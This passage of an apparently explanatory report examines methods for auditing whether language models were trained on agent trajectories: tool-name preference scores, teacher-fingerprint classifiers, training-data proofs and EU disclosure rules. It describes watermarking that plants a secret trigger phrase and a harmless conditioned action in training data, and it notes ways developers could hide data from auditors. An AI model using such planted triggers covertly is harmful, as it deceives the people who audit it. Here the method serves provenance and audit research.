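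$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right).$$

A score of 1 means no preference. If an agent uses the old name nine times and the new one once in one task, and each name three times in another, the ratios are 5 and 1 and the score is about 2.2. The researchers ran everything twice, reversing the order of the names the second time, in case agents prefer whichever name comes first.

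They fine-tuned four models on the same collection of trajectories. The table shows interface reliance before and after fine-tuning in three simulated environments.

| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Word game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.99 → 4.37 | 0.88 → 7.69 | 1.03 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 → 1.75 | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.53 → 2.65 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
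| Qwen3 14B | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.79 → 3.94 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

Trajectories can leave a strong preference for particular tool names, but an auditor who tested only the word game would have found nothing. The result also depends on the kind of test. AgentLM-70B, an older model fine-tuned on agent trajectories, scored 50.2 on online shopping tasks with the original action names, 2.3 when the researchers replaced them with synonyms, and zero when they used meaningless symbols. But when the model could choose between the old and new names on the same tasks, it showed no preference for the old ones, with an interface reliance of 0.93.

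These models had trained on the trajectories just before the test, which used the same environments. A base model that saw each trajectory about once, mixed with ten times as much other text, would presumably show weaker habits.

### Whether other training leaves the same traces

Some models favour a tool name without any known training on it. On operating-system tasks, GPT-3.5 had an interface reliance of 2.72, compared with 1.38 for AgentLM-13B, which had trained on trajectories from the same benchmark. Gu and colleagues class GPT-3.5 as not trained on agent trajectories, but its training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether flagging it for this score would be a false alarm.

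A more specific sign is an agent using an action name that isn't in its instructions. When the researchers renamed the shopping action `click` to `press`, a fine-tuned agent kept writing `click` even after error messages listed the valid actions. In the three environments where this habit was worst, models without the fine-tuning almost never showed it. Those models had presumably read plenty of public code and documentation, so this is some evidence that ordinary web text doesn't produce the habit.

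Other researchers look for the characteristic behavior of a particular "teacher" model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognize coding agents from the order of their actions, such as reading a file and then running a test. It identified the right agent for 85.7% of new trajectories, versus 11.1% by chance. A student model fine-tuned on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about half as far from its teacher as other pairs of models were from each other. However, this result comes from only one student-teacher pair, and both models ran in the same scaffold. Models released at about the same time also tended to behave alike.

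In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate habits from competence. On each customer-service task, they set aside the tools that every successful model used and checked whether two models agreed on optional tool use, such as looking up a reservation again before cancelling it. They combined this with measures of how models order their calls and reuse results. In a controlled distillation, the student became more similar to its teacher and less similar to another model by this combined measure, whereas older similarity measures rose for both. This is good evidence that the combined measure can detect something specific to a teacher.

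The results for commercial models are harder to interpret. The thinking version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was 82.7% similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly matching the 83.0% of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, which might suggest that Moonshot trained on Claude's trajectories. But the ordinary version of Kimi K2 scored 77.9%, below OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 79.5%. The two versions of Kimi K2 differ by 4.8 points, almost as much as the 5.9 points by which pairs of models from the same company exceeded pairs from different companies.

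Both methods also need a suspected teacher. If a developer generates trajectories with its own unreleased models, the auditor has no teacher to compare the model with. The auditor must then rely on the more general signs from the previous section, which training on code and documentation can also produce.

### A test for marked trajectories

The owner of a trajectory collection can avoid most of this ambiguity by adding a behavior to it that no other data would teach. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) add a harmless action to a few trajectories and a secret phrase to their prompts. For example, the prompt might end with "It is a thorny Issue." and the agent might list a folder's contents after creating a file. The owner later checks whether a suspect model performs the action more often when the phrase is in the prompt, and repeats the test with a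 meaningless phrase as a control.

The researchers fine-tuned models on collections of 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories, 5% of which they had marked. With one prompt and eight attempts, the average AUC was 0.943 for a seven-billion-parameter model. If the phrase raised the action's frequency from 10% to 50%, their formula implies that about 15 attempts would give 95% power at a 1% false positive rate. The test works through an ordinary customer interface, and it still worked when the researchers reduced each action to a one-sentence summary.

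This method is the closest thing to a validated test of exposure to agent data. It works only on collections that someone has marked, and 50 to 100 marked trajectories were enough to trigger it, so a positive result is not evidence of heavy exposure. It is also less reliable for small models on software tasks, where a model with three billion parameters gave AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.59.

### Whether the traces survive later training

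Meng and colleagues also continued to fine-tune a marked model on clean trajectories from the same source. Detection hardly changed until the clean data reached about 60% of the original collection's size, then weakened. Using more prompts could make up for most of the loss.

Commercial post-training can go far beyond that ratio. The shorter mid-training runs by Singhal and colleagues contained about 10 billion tokens of trajectories, and the full fine-tuning that followed was ten times as large. The models with trajectories in mid-training still kept the advantage on agent tasks described in the previous section. A general skill may last longer than an arbitrary habit because later agent training reinforces it.

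Mid-training also made models less likely to fill their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, fully fine-tuned models failed by filling the window in 4.1% of attempts without mid-training and 0.6% after 500 billion tokens of it. The whole repositories and other long documents in the mixture could explain this improvement just as well as the trajectories.

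After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and full fine-tuning, the score of NVIDIA's larger model rose from 11.7 to 15.7 on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, but fell from 53.9 to 51.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditor who looked only at SWE-bench Pro might have concluded that the model had no extra agent training.

### Whether the traces get stronger with more data

The four models in the tool-name experiment all trained on the same trajectories, yet their interface reliance on science tasks ranged from 2.65 to 7.69. An auditor who used this score to estimate how much agent data a model had seen would have concluded that Gemma 3 4B had seen far more than Qwen3 8B. The score also doesn't rise steadily with training. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a model for eight passes in another experiment, its preference for old names on database tasks rose early and later fell slightly.

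Scores after fine-tuning are no better for gauging exposure to agent trajectories. The table shows how two benchmark scores changed as Singhal and colleagues lengthened mid-training but kept the later fine-tuning the same. Trajectories made up about a tenth of the tokens throughout.

| Mid-training tokens (billions) | Trajectory tokens (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
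| 0 | 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 64.3 | 59.7 |
| 300 | 30 | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 64.5 | 62.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of the gain came from the first 10 billion trajectory tokens, so an auditor could barely tell 10 billion from 50 billion by the score. The multilingual score kept rising past that point. But the amounts of code and pull requests grew in step with the trajectories, so neither score isolates the effect of agent data.

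To estimate the amount, an auditor would need comparison models similar in size and training to the audited one, each trained on a known quantity of trajectories. The best precedent is the toxic-text experiment by Luo and colleagues, whose estimates were two to three percentage points too high. With an error of that size, an auditor could not distinguish developer A's 0.5% share from zero.

### The weakest premise at each level of access

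Which premise fails first depends on what the auditor can inspect.

| The auditor has | Weakest premise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer only | Access is enough | The developer may have built it before collecting any trajectories |
| Generated text | Other training leaves different traces | Post-training also teaches tool habits |
| Token probabilities | Other training leaves different traces | Code, logs and post-training can all lower the loss on tool calls |
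| Final weights | The traces survive | Agent data in post-training may hide differences from earlier stages |
| Base and final weights | More data leaves stronger traces | Nobody has measured how the traces vary with the amount |

With the base weights, an auditor can rule out post-training as an explanation and run the fine-tuning test from the previous section. Code-rich training remains a serious alternative explanation, but the auditor can at least test it against comparison models. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in post-trained form, so the "final weights" row applies to it.

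### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that somebody builds a test that catches 80% of heavy cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If $b$ is the share of models with heavy exposure, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}.$$

The test flags 80% of models with heavy exposure to agent trajectories and 10% of other models, but the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common heavy exposure is. If 200 of 1,000 models have heavy exposure, the test flags 160 of them and 80 of the other 800, so 67% of its flags are correct. If only 50 do, it flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950, so 30% are correct.

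The base rate of heavy exposure depends on the definition of "heavy". Singhal and colleagues report that the training of frontier coding models now includes a mid-training stage with agent data. Among new coding models, it may therefore be quite common for agent data to make up a tenth of the last training stage, but still rare for it to make up 1% of all training tokens. An auditor who uses the base rate for the first definition to support an accusation under the second will overstate the evidence.

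A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. In the case with 50 heavy models in 1,000, if both tests had the same error rates, both would flag 32 of the heavy models and about 10 of the others, so 77% of the models flagged by both would be heavy.

Now suppose that both tests wrongly flag the same 95 models, those whose developers used unusually large amounts of code. They still agree on 32 heavy models. Requiring agreement then removes some of the correct alarms but none of the false ones, so only 25% of the joint alarms are correct, a smaller share than for one test alone.

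Many of the available tests could be wrong for the same reason. Several of the better membership scores that Shi and colleagues tested start from token probabilities, so they could all be misleading if a set of trajectories is easy to predict because it contains familiar code. A corpus full of pull requests, tool manuals and build logs could also produce a low loss on tool calls, a good command of a scaffold's syntax and fast learning on agent tasks, even though these look like more varied evidence. Recall of an agent's failed edit from a published run would be more independent evidence.

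### An experiment that would measure the error rates

Researchers could find out how well detection works by training matched models and hiding which is which:

1. Start several copies of an open base model from the same checkpoint and mid-train each on the same number of tokens. Trajectories make up 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% or 30% of the mixture, and replace the other sources in equal proportion.
2. Add hard negatives, which contain no trajectories but resemble models that do. One group gets extra code, pull requests and build logs, another gets chat data and tool documentation, and a third gets pull requests rewritten as a series of steps.
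3. Train further models in which the same number of trajectory tokens comes early instead of late, to separate the two definitions of "heavy".
4. Vary the scaffolds and the loss mask, and keep some scaffolds secret from the auditors.
5. Give some of the models identical post-training with agent data.
6. Have auditors fix their tests and thresholds on one group of models, then judge another group without knowing the answers. They should report separately whether each model saw any trajectories and how many.

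The graded shares would show whether a test can estimate how much of a model's training data was agent trajectories. The hard negatives would give the relevant false positive rate, because a test that only distinguishes agent-trained models from models trained on web pages could be detecting code instead of agent trajectories.

Showing that a test has a low false positive rate takes many negatives, meaning models without heavy exposure to agent trajectories. If the test makes no mistakes on 29 of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 10%. Being equally confident that the rate is below 1% takes 299 negatives with no mistakes. These figures are optimistic, because 29 copies of one base model are far more alike than models from 29 developers.

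Singhal and colleagues have already done a small part of this experiment by training two models with 100 billion tokens of mid-training each, one with trajectories and one without. Each such run is expensive. Smaller models would be cheaper, but the watermark results suggest their traces may be weaker. A developer who expects a test can also weaken the traces it relies on, so the experiment's error rates would be a best case.

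### Proofs of training data

An auditor with the developer's cooperation could count the trajectories in the corpus, but would need a way to check that the corpus was the one used in training. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* observed in 2023 that developers could in theory prove which data mixture they used at each stage, but usually made general claims that nobody could verify. The paper found this especially common for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where agent data is now routine.

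In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a protocol in which the developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data in order, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then checks whether training on that data would have produced those checkpoints.

One check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, memorization is the average loss on unseen validation text minus the loss on the document:

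$$M(d, W) = \bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{val}}(W) - \mathcal{L}(d, W).$$

Suppose the validation loss stays at 2.50 while a trajectory's loss falls from 2.48 to 2.40 between two checkpoints. The trajectory's memorization, which is the validation loss minus its own loss, rises from 0.02 to 0.10. This fits the claim that the developer trained on it between those checkpoints. If the developer had left it out, the rise should be no larger than for unseen text. On GPT-2, testing 1% of the data was enough to detect when the developer had skipped even a small part of the training data between two checkpoints.

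A developer who wanted to hide heavy exposure would train on trajectories left out of the training transcript. The memorization check can't find those because the auditor doesn't have them. Choi and colleagues simulated this by secretly adding 5% of GitHub code to one training segment. The weights moved further than usual in that segment, and repeating the training with only the declared data produced noticeably different weights.

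Repeating all of the training would be far too expensive, so the choice of segments matters. Suppose developer A saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens, giving 200 segments of pretraining and 10 of mid-training, and hid trajectories throughout mid-training. An auditor who repeated 20 segments chosen at random would have a 64% chance of including one with hidden trajectories. Repeating a single mid-training segment would be enough, at about 0.5% of the cost of the original training. The other checks would add about 1.3%.

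The protocol also has to stop a developer from inventing a different corpus that leads to the same final weights. It derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the whole dataset, so changing one document changes both. The developer therefore has to adopt the scheme before training.

The checks can miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few segments. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates that data during training. A developer could therefore prove what was in its mid-training corpus and still leave most of its agent data unverified. The auditor also needs access to the weights and data, and hardware that can repeat parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that companies may refuse to share training transcripts for commercial reasons.

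Repeating a segment of mid-training should expose a developer's deletion of agent trajectories from a disclosed training record. The later test of data order, described in the section on dataset inference, takes less compute to check the record but can't detect such a deletion.

### The EU's public summary

The EU requires providers to disclose much less in their summaries of training content. This requirement has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement has begun, but compliance is still incomplete.

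Even a complete summary would probably not show whether a model had heavy exposure to agent trajectories. They would presumably come under synthetic data, or under user data if they came from customers' sessions, and the template has no field for their share of any training stage. Developers A and B could both tick the box for more than ten trillion tokens of text and report that they used synthetic data. A reader couldn't tell which had used four times as many trajectory tokens, or which had concentrated them at the end of training. The template would need a field for the number of trajectory tokens in each stage, and a regulator would need something like a training transcript to check the figures.
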